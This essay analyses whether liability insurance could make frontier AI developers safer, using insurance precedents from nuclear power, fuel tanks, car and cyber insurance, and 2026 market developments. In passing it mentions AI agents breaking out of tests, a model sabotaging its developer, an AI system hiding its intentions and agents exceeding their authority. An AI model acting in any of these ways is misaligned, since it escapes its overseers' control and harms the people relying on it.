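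Unlike a developer, an insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins the race. If it covers several developers, it benefits when safety research that one of them pays for helps the others. Insurers must also plan for rare losses. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. But that means preparing for the worst year in 200, which may not include a catastrophe expected only once in 1,000 years (a yearly probability of 0.1%).

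Trout expects insurers to work harder at preventing losses when they have a few large customers. Industry insiders told him that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can start with little research and learn from the claims, but a single catastrophe could bankrupt it, so it has to study that risk in advance. He cites studies that fit this pattern, in which pollution insurance sometimes increased routine pollution but seemed to reduce disasters such as oil spills.

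*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also concludes that one specialised insurer would probably do more to improve safety than several competing ones. If insurers competed, one could pay to make a developer safer and then lose that developer to a competitor that offered a lower premium because it hadn't paid for the improvement. Under negligence law, however, an insurer that covered the whole industry might want to keep its standards low, because courts judge care partly by what the industry usually does. Strict liability would remove that motive, because the insurer would have to pay for the harm whatever the standard was.

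### Mandatory cover without captives

Trout proposes a law that would require the few developers at the frontier to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread harm from AI agents. Only insurers with a strong financial rating could provide them. He thinks a broader law that required perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes or give them little thought.

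Under Trout's proposal, developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a developer owns and that covers only that developer. He expects that the largest technology companies would otherwise insure themselves this way. If a captive paid victims $2 billion, its parent would lose $2 billion. A captive would still make the developer set aside money for victims, but its managers would have little reason or power to challenge the parent's safety plan.

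Trout doubts that commercial insurers would willingly offer much more than $500 million of this cover. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to them. If developers failed to form one, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

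A mutual with five members, like a captive, would be owned by the companies it insures, and the members might agree on weak conditions that suited them all. Trout expects them to police one another, because each would have a vote and would share the cost of the others' mistakes. If members split losses equally, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each of the other four $400 million, which gives them a good reason to monitor one another. But the developer that caused the harm would also pay only $400 million, so the mutual would need to charge risky members more or make them pay a large deductible.

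### What a lower premium could pay for

Even $2 billion is only 0.2% of the harm in the example of a $1 trillion catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.1%. Suppose the developer had $100 billion of cover, five times what Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide for one company. A fair premium would be $100 million a year. The safeguard costs $300 million and halves the probability, so it would reduce the premium by $50 million. It would also reduce the expected loss of the developer's own $50 billion in assets, which would be at risk once the insurance ran out. That would raise the saving to $75 million, still too little for the developer to buy the safeguard. The premium reduction alone could justify the purchase only if the developer had at least $600 billion of cover.

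The result changes if the safeguard also prevents smaller losses. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one of the developer's agents will cause a $6 billion accident, for instance by disabling a payment network, and the safeguard halves that too:

| Loss covered | Fair yearly premium without the safeguard | Fair yearly premium with the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first $100 billion of a catastrophe | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
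| The $6 billion accident | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Both | $700 million | $350 million | $350 million |

The developer would now save money by buying the safeguard. This would be true even with only $20 billion of cover, when the total saving would be $310 million. The overlap between small and large risks therefore matters much more here than the size of the policy.

However, a developer with $50 billion could pay for a $6 billion accident itself. Even without insurance, the safeguard would save it $325 million a year, so a developer that understood the risk and expected to be sued would buy it. Insurance would make a difference if the developer underestimated the risk. If it thought the accident had a 2% chance instead of 10%, it would expect to save only $85 million and would turn the safeguard down. An insurer with a better estimate could charge for the real risk.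 Overconfidence is one of several problems that Trout thinks matter more for large developers than being unable to pay.

A cheaper measure that prevents only the smaller accident could remove the developer's financial reason to adopt the safeguard. If a $50 million filter halved the chance of the smaller accident but did nothing about the catastrophe, the developer would buy it, and adding the $300 million safeguard would then reduce the premium by only $200 million. An insurer could make the safeguard a condition of cover, but a competitor could drop the condition, charge $200 million more and still leave the developer $100 million better off. An insurer without competitors could insist on the safeguard, though a mutual might choose not to because its members would have to pay for it.

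### Insurers as verifiers

Weil accepts that the most extreme risks would hardly affect premiums, since a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer as well. He still wants insurers to do the job that other proposals give to auditors, whom developers would typically choose and pay. The government would set minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct. Insurers, rather than the government, would judge which models were safe and write the safety requirements into their policies.

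An insurer with $20 billion at stake loses no more from a $1 trillion catastrophe than from a $20 billion one, so Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Disclosure would let officials see whether an insurer had ignored the worst possibilities. Liability could punish an insurer for hiding an alarming test result, but it would be hard to apply to honest optimism. A catastrophe would not prove that an insurer was wrong to estimate the yearly risk at 0.1%. It might also leave the insurer with no money, so a regulator would have to look for false assessments before a catastrophe happened. Weil wants the government to keep overseeing the risks that premiums do not reflect.

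He also argues that largely the same precautions prevent insurable losses and catastrophes. His examples are better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents. The argument is fairly convincing for agents, because a developer that lets a weak agent break out of a test might do the same with a dangerous one. It is less convincing for biological weapons. A filter that stops people from making a pathogen would prevent few small claims, so it would do little to reduce the premium.

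Weil relies on competition to keep premiums accurate, since an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. That should work for losses that happen every few years, but an insurer that ignored a 0.1% yearly risk would have a 95% chance of going 50 years without paying for it. Trout expects competing insurers to undercharge for a new risk to win customers and collect data, which is one reason he prefers a single insurer. But if that insurer misjudged the risk, developers couldn't switch to another.

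### Could insurers judge AI risks?

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could neither model most of the serious risks from AI nor persuade developers to reduce them. They base this largely on cyber insurance, where they say insurers have mostly failed to reduce their customers' risk. Trout replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that these concerns are reasons to design the market carefully, not to give up on it.

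One concern is that insurers lack data. Companies do not have to report many AI incidents, and past losses can be a poor guide when technology and attackers change. For example, an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led cyber insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Trout answers that every new risk lacks a history of losses, and that insurers can cheaply test an AI system by attacking it themselves, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant. He concedes that the speed of change is a problem. Tests are also only a partial substitute for data, because they can show that a model would help someone make a pathogen but not how many people will try.

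Trout's review of other catastrophic risks suggests that insurers do fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and badly with ones they have not thought of, such as the business closures caused by Covid-19. He therefore wants insurers to work through possible AI disasters regularly, so that they are at least less likely to overlook one.

Insurers may also struggle to tell a careful company from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers usually rely on questionnaires, which often miss important technical details, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improves its security may therefore get little or no discount. An insurer that inspected companies more closely might lose customers to a competitor. But Trout says cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously. He adds that even crude premiums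 would discourage excessive activity, because a developer would pay more as it grew.

A premium based on revenue would do that, but it would not fall if the developer bought the $300 million safeguard. It also would not rise if the developer used a dangerous new model only inside the company, where it earned no revenue. Crude pricing might slow the industry down without improving anyone's safety plan. Trout largely accepts this, but he thinks developers are probably moving too fast, so he would still see a slowdown as a benefit.

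Even an insurer that could inspect everything would need to know which safeguards to ask for. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on this beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They add that after a cyberattack, the lawyers provided by insurers sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, so insurers learn less from their claims. Trout points out that cyber insurers eventually agreed on some basic requirements. He also argues that a government agency would have similar trouble, because most of the experts work for AI companies. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that regulators face many of the same difficulties, but say regulators could at least build up the missing data by making companies report incidents.

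The same lawyers illustrate another danger, that insurers may find it cheaper to protect a company from lawsuits than to prevent harm. Trout agrees that this has happened. He recommends transparency laws and, for certain catastrophes, liability without proof of negligence, which would make hiding evidence of carelessness much less useful. Both sides approve of SB 53's reporting requirements.

Researchers disagree more about catastrophes. Thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model, so one flaw could lead to a huge number of claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond by avoiding large policies, which might lead some companies to ignore the biggest risks altogether. Trout also expects insurers to avoid these risks, so he would consider making cover mandatory. He thinks an insurer that had to bear billions of dollars of this risk would work hard to reduce it, as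 he says insurers have done in nuclear power. Experience with cyber insurance can't show who is right, because most cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes.

It also remains unclear whether insurers could recognise a good safety plan, but checking that a developer follows its plan is easier. Even an insurer that cannot judge whether a test for biological risks is the right one can find out whether the developer ran it before releasing the model, and can threaten to withdraw cover if it did not. For a developer that needed insurance to operate, losing cover would be much worse than SB 53's penalties. But the developer would also have a new reason to promise less in its plan, unless the insurer knew enough to reject a weak one.

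## Did insurance make other dangerous industries safer?

Insurance seems to have prevented thousands of leaks from underground fuel tanks, but it may have made driving more deadly. This evidence comes from comparing US states that changed their insurance rules with states that did not. Advocates of AI insurance often cite nuclear power, where insurers have inspected reactors for decades and serious incidents have become much rarer. Sceptics cite cyber insurance, which they say has done little to stop hackers. Both cases are weaker evidence, because factors other than insurance also affect whether an industry becomes safer.

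### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended several times, makes the owners of US nuclear reactors responsible for all nuclear harm to the public, even if a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, an owner must also waive most of its legal defences, so victims would not have to prove negligence. In return, the law limits what the industry can owe for one accident. The money would come in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

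| Layer | Amount per accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million | The insurers of the site where the accident happened |
| Industry payments | About $15 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | About $750 million | The same owners, up to 5% more |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whatever Congress approves | The law does not name a source |

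Owners pay the industry layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount. Owners owe the same amount for every reactor, however well they run it, so about 97% of the money available before the surcharge costs a careless owner no more than a careful one. But each owner could lose $158 million per reactor because of someone else's accident, which gives it a reason to care how other companies operate. Friedman's proposal for shared liability among AI developers relies on the same incentive.

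American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies, sells all of the private cover in the first layer. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for it, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is about 0.2% of the amount covered, compared with the 6–10% that AI developers might have to pay for catastrophe cover. The pool's engineers regularly inspect plants and share their findings and recommendations with the owners, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). Because accidents are too rare for insurers to learn much from past claims, the pool also models how accidents might happen.

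The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to the largest number of claims. The pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. No US accident has exceeded the first layer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure the cost of making a damaged reactor safe, and they must now carry at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by electricity companies, sells it.

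The industry also responded to Three Mile Island by founding its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants and spreads good practices between them, and the mutual requires its members to belong to it. Trout cites a company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sending the warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

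Trout says that critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and that each plant produces more electricity. He also says that insurers judged the danger well despite having very little data. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report put the figure at one in 20,000. For 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate means an incident every four years, and the government's means one every 210 years.

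It is harder to show that insurers caused the improvement in safety. Every commercial reactor had to have this cover, so there were no uninsured plants to compare. The Price-Anderson Act was also already 22 years old at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Afterwards the NRC tightened its rules, INPO started work, and owners learned that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor shut down for safety reasons earns nothing. The insurers probably helped, particularly by making INPO membership a condition of cover, but nobody has separated their effect from the regulator's.

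Changes at the NRC may eventually provide a better test of how much insurers and INPO contribute to plant safety. The agency has lost senior staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC has also sped up licensing by letting applicants reuse safety data from government demonstration projects, though it says it will still review each application independently. If plants stayed just as safe under a weaker regulator, insurers and INPO would deserve more of the credit.

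### Trout's case for copying nuclear law

In 2024 Trout proposed similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit and whether or not it had been negligent, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that making one company liable reduces litigation and stops the same disaster from producing claims against many of an insurer's customers at once. The limit would keep premiums affordable. He thinks it would barely weaken deterrence, because a company cannot lose more than its assets, and because liability far above $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than make it safer.

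This last claim is doubtful for the largest developers. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion catastrophe had a yearly probability of 0.1%, and a $300 million safeguard would halve that probability. If liability were limited to $200 billion, even a developer that could pay for all the damage would save only $100 million a year by using the safeguard, and so would not buy it. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act similarly argue that its liability limit subsidises nuclear power by sparing the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that US reactor owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

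The nuclear system would also be hard to reproduce with so few AI companies. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same amount, and $40 billion to raise $200 billion.

Trout expects AI insurers to behave like nuclear insurers, because they would have to pool their money to offer enough cover and so would not compete. This is plausible, and frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few operators, rare disasters and an industry-wide reputation. But nuclear engineers can trace how a broken pump might lead to a meltdown, whereas nobody can yet trace in similar detail how a model might come to sabotage its developer. Developers also replace their models within months, while a reactor stays much the same from year to year.

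Trout's evidence that the nuclear insurers and INPO are effective comes mainly from scholars who studied how they work, not from comparisons of accident rates. US reactors also need a licence from the NRC to operate, and Trout himself says insurance would not fully replace AI regulation. Nuclear power is therefore a good precedent for adding insurers to a strong regulator, but weak evidence of what insurers could do without one.

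### Boilers, buildings and crash tests

In the nineteenth century, steam boilers often exploded and killed people nearby. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections, so its engineers could find a corroded boiler before it failed. Explosions later became much rarer. But manufacturers were also making better boilers, and states were starting to regulate them. Massachusetts wrote detailed rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory had killed 58 people. The inspections probably prevented some explosions, but we can't tell how many from the decline alone. A boiler's owner also had more reason to welcome an inspector than an AI developer might, since an explosion would destroy his own factory.

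Trout gives several other examples in which insurers went beyond paying claims. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick and improved firefighters' equipment. When electricity created new fire hazards, insurers paid for the development of safety standards and certificates. The best-known result is Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s. These efforts are well documented, but Trout does not estimate how many fires they prevented. Cities were also adopting building codes and setting up professional fire departments, and electric lights were replacing candles and gas lamps.

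AI insurers could copy this work by paying for better safety tests, but a test may predict less about an AI model than about a cable. A laboratory can overload a cable until it burns and learn how other cables of that design will behave, whereas a model might pass a test and then act differently when somebody gives it new tools or finds a way around its safeguards.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Trout says insurers' crash ratings and their lobbying for compulsory airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Insurers may have contributed, but the institute began its regular crash-test ratings only in 1995, when the federal government had already been setting safety standards for cars for more than 25 years. Roads and emergency medicine had improved too. The airbag campaign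 is also an odd argument for incentives over prescriptive rules, since the insurers were lobbying for such a rule. Crash ratings work partly because buyers want to survive a crash, whereas few customers would pay more for an AI model because it was less likely to hurt strangers.

Workers' compensation may be a closer parallel, because it made employers liable for workplace injuries without proof of negligence. US states adopted it in the 1910s, and insurers sent safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. But those years also included the Depression, the growth of trade unions and a world war, any of which could have affected injury rates.

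### Underground fuel tanks

In 1988 the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, such as petrol stations, to show they could pay for leaks, which can poison drinking water. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that owners could join instead of buying private insurance. The funds typically charged $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or rusting. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

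Private insurers charged for risk. One large insurer's price list ran from $185 a year for a new tank with double walls to $1,850 for a tank with a single wall that was at least 35 years old. It took 10% off for an advanced leak detector and added 10–20% if the site had leaked before. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change. Their results for Michigan and Illinois were:

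| Yearly leaks per 100 facilities | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |

Leaks fell in Illinois too, largely because new federal standards required better tanks everywhere. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois, or about 400 fewer leaks a year. Over eight years, that added up to more than 3,000 avoided leaks and roughly $400 million saved in cleanup costs. The comparison with Indiana suggests an even larger effect.

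Yin and colleagues tested several other explanations for the larger fall in leaks in Michigan. About the same share of facilities closed in Michigan and Illinois, so closures don't explain the difference. Among facilities that stayed open throughout, leaks also fell much more in Michigan, and owners there got rid of more old tanks. Private insurance might have tempted owners to hide leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and anyone buying the site would normally test the soil. Federal officials saw no sign that owners with private insurance were less likely to report leaks.

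Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leaks had fallen by the same percentage as those in Illinois, it would have had about 3.5 per 100 facilities after the change. The actual figure of 2.56 was still 27% lower, but by this measure private insurance prevented about 240 leaks a year instead of 400. Because only one state made the switch, something else that changed in Michigan in 1995 could also have reduced leaks.

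In all three states, regulators inspected tanks, federal technical standards applied, and owners had some kind of financial cover. Only Michigan's owners started to pay more if their tanks were dangerous. R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* is therefore misleading when it presents this research as a comparison of private insurance with government inspection. The research is strong evidence for charging customers according to risk, but it does not show that insurance can replace rules or that insured companies are safer than uninsured ones.

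*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) also found that insurance reduced leaks from fuel tanks. It argues that compulsory insurance can succeed where fines fail because small companies go bankrupt instead of paying them, and where safety rules fail because agencies cannot inspect every company. An agency can check a fuel station's insurance much more easily than its pipes. Frontier AI developers could also go bankrupt after a catastrophe, but there are few enough for a regulator to inspect them all.

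A more important difference from AI is that most fuel tank leaks came from corrosion, which engineers understood, and an owner could almost eliminate the risk by buying a better tank. Insurers could also check their prices against claims from tens of thousands of sites. They might be able to do something similar for frequent, limited accidents involving AI agents, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have neither claims to learn from nor a safeguard it knew would work.

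### Compulsory car insurance

Most US states made drivers buy liability insurance during the late twentieth century. These laws should help accident victims, but they also mean that some drivers no longer pay for the harm they cause. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1998 to test whether those drivers became less careful.

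The study used the new laws requiring insurance as a natural experiment to estimate what happened when drivers bought it only because they had to. Simply comparing states with more and fewer uninsured drivers could have been misleading, because people might buy insurance in response to dangerous roads. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Each point of reduction raised traffic deaths by about 2%, which implies a total increase of nearly 5%.

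The result is less certain than those numbers make it seem. When Cohen and Dehejia looked directly at whether deaths rose after a state made insurance compulsory, the answer depended on how they did the calculation. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would have hidden some of the harm. The estimated effect was also no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the few years around each law, although this left them with much less data. *On the Road Again*, a study of US states from 1982 to 2006, supports their conclusion by finding that traffic deaths rose after states increased the minimum amount of cover, though other changes could have contributed.

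Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue whoever caused the accident. These laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%, which is some of the best evidence that the threat of liability makes people more careful, even when their own lives are already at risk.

Car insurers in those years couldn't watch their customers drive, and each customer's premium was too small to give them much reason to try. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake could afford to keep engineers at an AI developer all year. But if it set premiums by the developer's revenue instead, compulsory insurance might make developers less careful, as it seems to have done with drivers.

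### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would make computer networks safer, as fire insurers do for buildings by offering discounts for precautions such as sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and could update their requirements every year, much faster than the government could change its rules. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the market grew but did not make networks safer in this way.

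They trace the problem partly to how cyber insurance began. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. Other states followed, victims sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. By 2015 the average company with a data breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs, more than it spent on detecting and investigating the breach. An insurer could therefore save as much money through good lawyers as through better security at the companies it insured.

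Insurers did start asking for specific defences, but they struggled to check whether clients had them fully in place. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that clients and brokers also resisted closer checks. In 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting, Congress passed a law to make companies in critical industries report cyberattacks to the government.

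This is convincing evidence that insurers did not do what officials had hoped, but weaker evidence about whether insurance improved safety. Schwarcz and Wolff mostly describe how insurers behaved and do not compare attacks on similar companies with and without cover, so they cannot rule out that cyberattacks would have become even more damaging without insurance.

There are some signs of improvement. According to Trout, insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard, although software companies and governments also promoted it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, describe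 cyber insurance as a thriving $16.6 billion business in the United States and expect AI insurance to develop similarly.

But insurers can do well without their customers becoming safer. An insurer whose claims double can stay profitable by doubling its premiums, which is roughly what happened after the surge in ransomware. Improvement was also slow. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify what customers told insurers. Frontier AI could change radically in about five years.

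Of these cases, cyber risk is the most similar to AI in what an insurer would have to understand. The technology changes quickly, attackers adapt to new defences, and many companies depend on the same few suppliers. Frontier AI is more like nuclear power in that an insurer would have few companies to inspect but could face large losses. Much of the disagreement between Trout and the sceptics is about which similarity matters more. With only a few customers, an insurer could study each developer closely instead of relying on superficial questionnaires, but it would still have to work out which safeguards to demand.

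### Features the successes share

Insurance improved safety most where insurers could see what made a customer dangerous and the customer could change it. An owner who replaced a rusty fuel tank paid a lower premium the next year. A boiler inspector could point to a crack and tell the owner to repair it. Car insurers could not observe careless driving directly, and cyber insurers often could not tell whether a customer had set up its defences properly.

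The government was also responsible for much of the improvement. Federal law made tank owners report leaks, which helped insurers charge riskier owners more, and the NRC could shut down a reactor whose owner ignored advice. Cyber insurers had less to learn from because there was no general reporting requirement for most of their history. Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from, but they shared the risk through a pool, so an owner could not escape inspections by moving to a cheaper insurer.

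A law could give AI insurers some of these advantages by making cover compulsory, requiring developers to report incidents and encouraging insurers to form a pool. Insurers would still have to find out which safeguards work. They might learn this fairly quickly for the kinds of accident that AI agents cause often, by comparing how much damage different developers' agents did. They would have to rely on researchers' judgement for risks such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that hides its intentions, as nuclear insurers relied on engineers, but that judgement would be based on much less science.

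## Will insurers cover frontier AI, and what can insurance regulation change?

Businesses that use AI often have some insurance against the harm it causes, although many of their policies don't mention AI. Developers of frontier models can buy much less insurance than they would need to pay what they might owe after a catastrophe. Insurance regulation could help both groups get insurance, but few of the available measures would make developers more careful.

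### Businesses that use AI

Insurers wrote most business policies before generative AI spread, so the policies neither promise to cover it nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites *Underwriting the Agent Economy* for the claim that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led that study, sells AI policies, so it benefits if businesses worry about their existing ones. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

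In 2026 many insurers prepared to withdraw silent cover. US states regulate insurance, and insurers usually have to file changes to their standard wording with a state commissioner. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for the industry, made three AI exclusions available in January. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS also cites an April report by The Information that commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

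Some of the exclusions are very broad. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because the person suing it alleges that it used AI. But insurers with approval to add an exclusion don't have to use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited around the time of Anthropic's share sale. CSIS warns that many businesses will treat uninsurable uses of AI as if they were illegal, but there is little evidence so far for or against this forecast about future renewals.

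CSIS also relies on a table that matches 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. This count exaggerates the problem because it includes combinations nobody would expect to be covered, such as employment insurance for a patent dispute, and because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. The table is also adapted from a 2023 analysis, so it can't show what changed in 2026.

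A small market for explicit AI cover has appeared. Munich Re pays if a model's error rate rises above an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million of losses from models that perform badly or break regulations, and AIUC covers up to $50 million for AI agents that pass tests against its own standard. According to the National Law Review, Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027, covering losses such as those caused by an agent exceeding its authority. But some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain.

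The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI cover to develop as cyber cover did, and think fears that AI risks can't be insured will prove exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and insurers have started selling new ones without government help. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about businesses that use AI. But even a healthy insurance market for these businesses might put little pressure on AI developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, apart from some intellectual property claims. If a hospital paid $1 million a year for a model and lost $50 million because of a fault, the hospital or its insurer could recover at most $1 million under the contract. Injured patients never agreed to that limit and could still sue OpenAI.

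### Developers' own cover

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. The report's sources disagreed about the figure. Even $300 million would be about 0.5% of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors, and far less than the copyright claims it already faced. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. They have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive would put money aside but leave the risk with the company.

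Anthropic warns more explicitly about catastrophes in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026. It writes that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the possible harm, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It adds that it might be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that cover is unavailable. But an executive at Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, has also said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity to cover the developers of frontier models.

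Anthropic can pay large claims without insurance. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. A $300 million policy would add about 0.2% to what Anthropic could pay victims. Any safety benefit would come mainly from the insurer's inspections, and an insurer with only $300 million at stake has limited reason to pay for good ones.

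Older policies may not help developers much either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive. The plaintiffs had accused Meta of negligent design, and people harmed by an AI model might well accuse its developer of the same. A developer could therefore discover only after a disaster that its silent cover did not apply.

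### The Berliner criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to businesses' use of generative AI:

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Nobody can easily tell a random failure from a built-in fault |
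| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One failure could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate, stable size | Fines and lost reputation can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to estimate the risk | There is little history, and uses of AI differ widely |
| Information | Customers who know little that it does not | It struggles to check how customers manage AI |
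| Premiums | A price that covers costs and customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price |
| Coverage limits | Limits that are safe for it and useful to customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Insurance might protect companies that spread harmful content |
| Legality | Clear and lawful obligations | Laws on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

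CSIS says the assessment found outright failures on three criteria, including maximum possible loss and information. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another, but AI has problems with both. Losses blamed on AI-generated falsehoods vary too widely for an average to be much use to an insurer. They have ranged from C$812, after an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, to $25 million, after criminals used a deepfake to deceive an engineering company.

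The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and expects that in the medium term losses will become frequent enough to study. More claims would help insurers price chatbots' mistakes but not engineered pandemics, because good statistics on pandemics would require many of them to happen. A catastrophe's maximum loss would also be far higher than that of almost anything an ordinary business does with AI.

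Unequal information may be the easiest of the three problems to fix for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that an insurer could inspect each one closely. At present, insurers often cannot even examine the models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers were having to price uncertainty instead of measurable risk. But a developer that wanted more cover could grant insurers access and agree to inspections.

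### Why losses would arrive together

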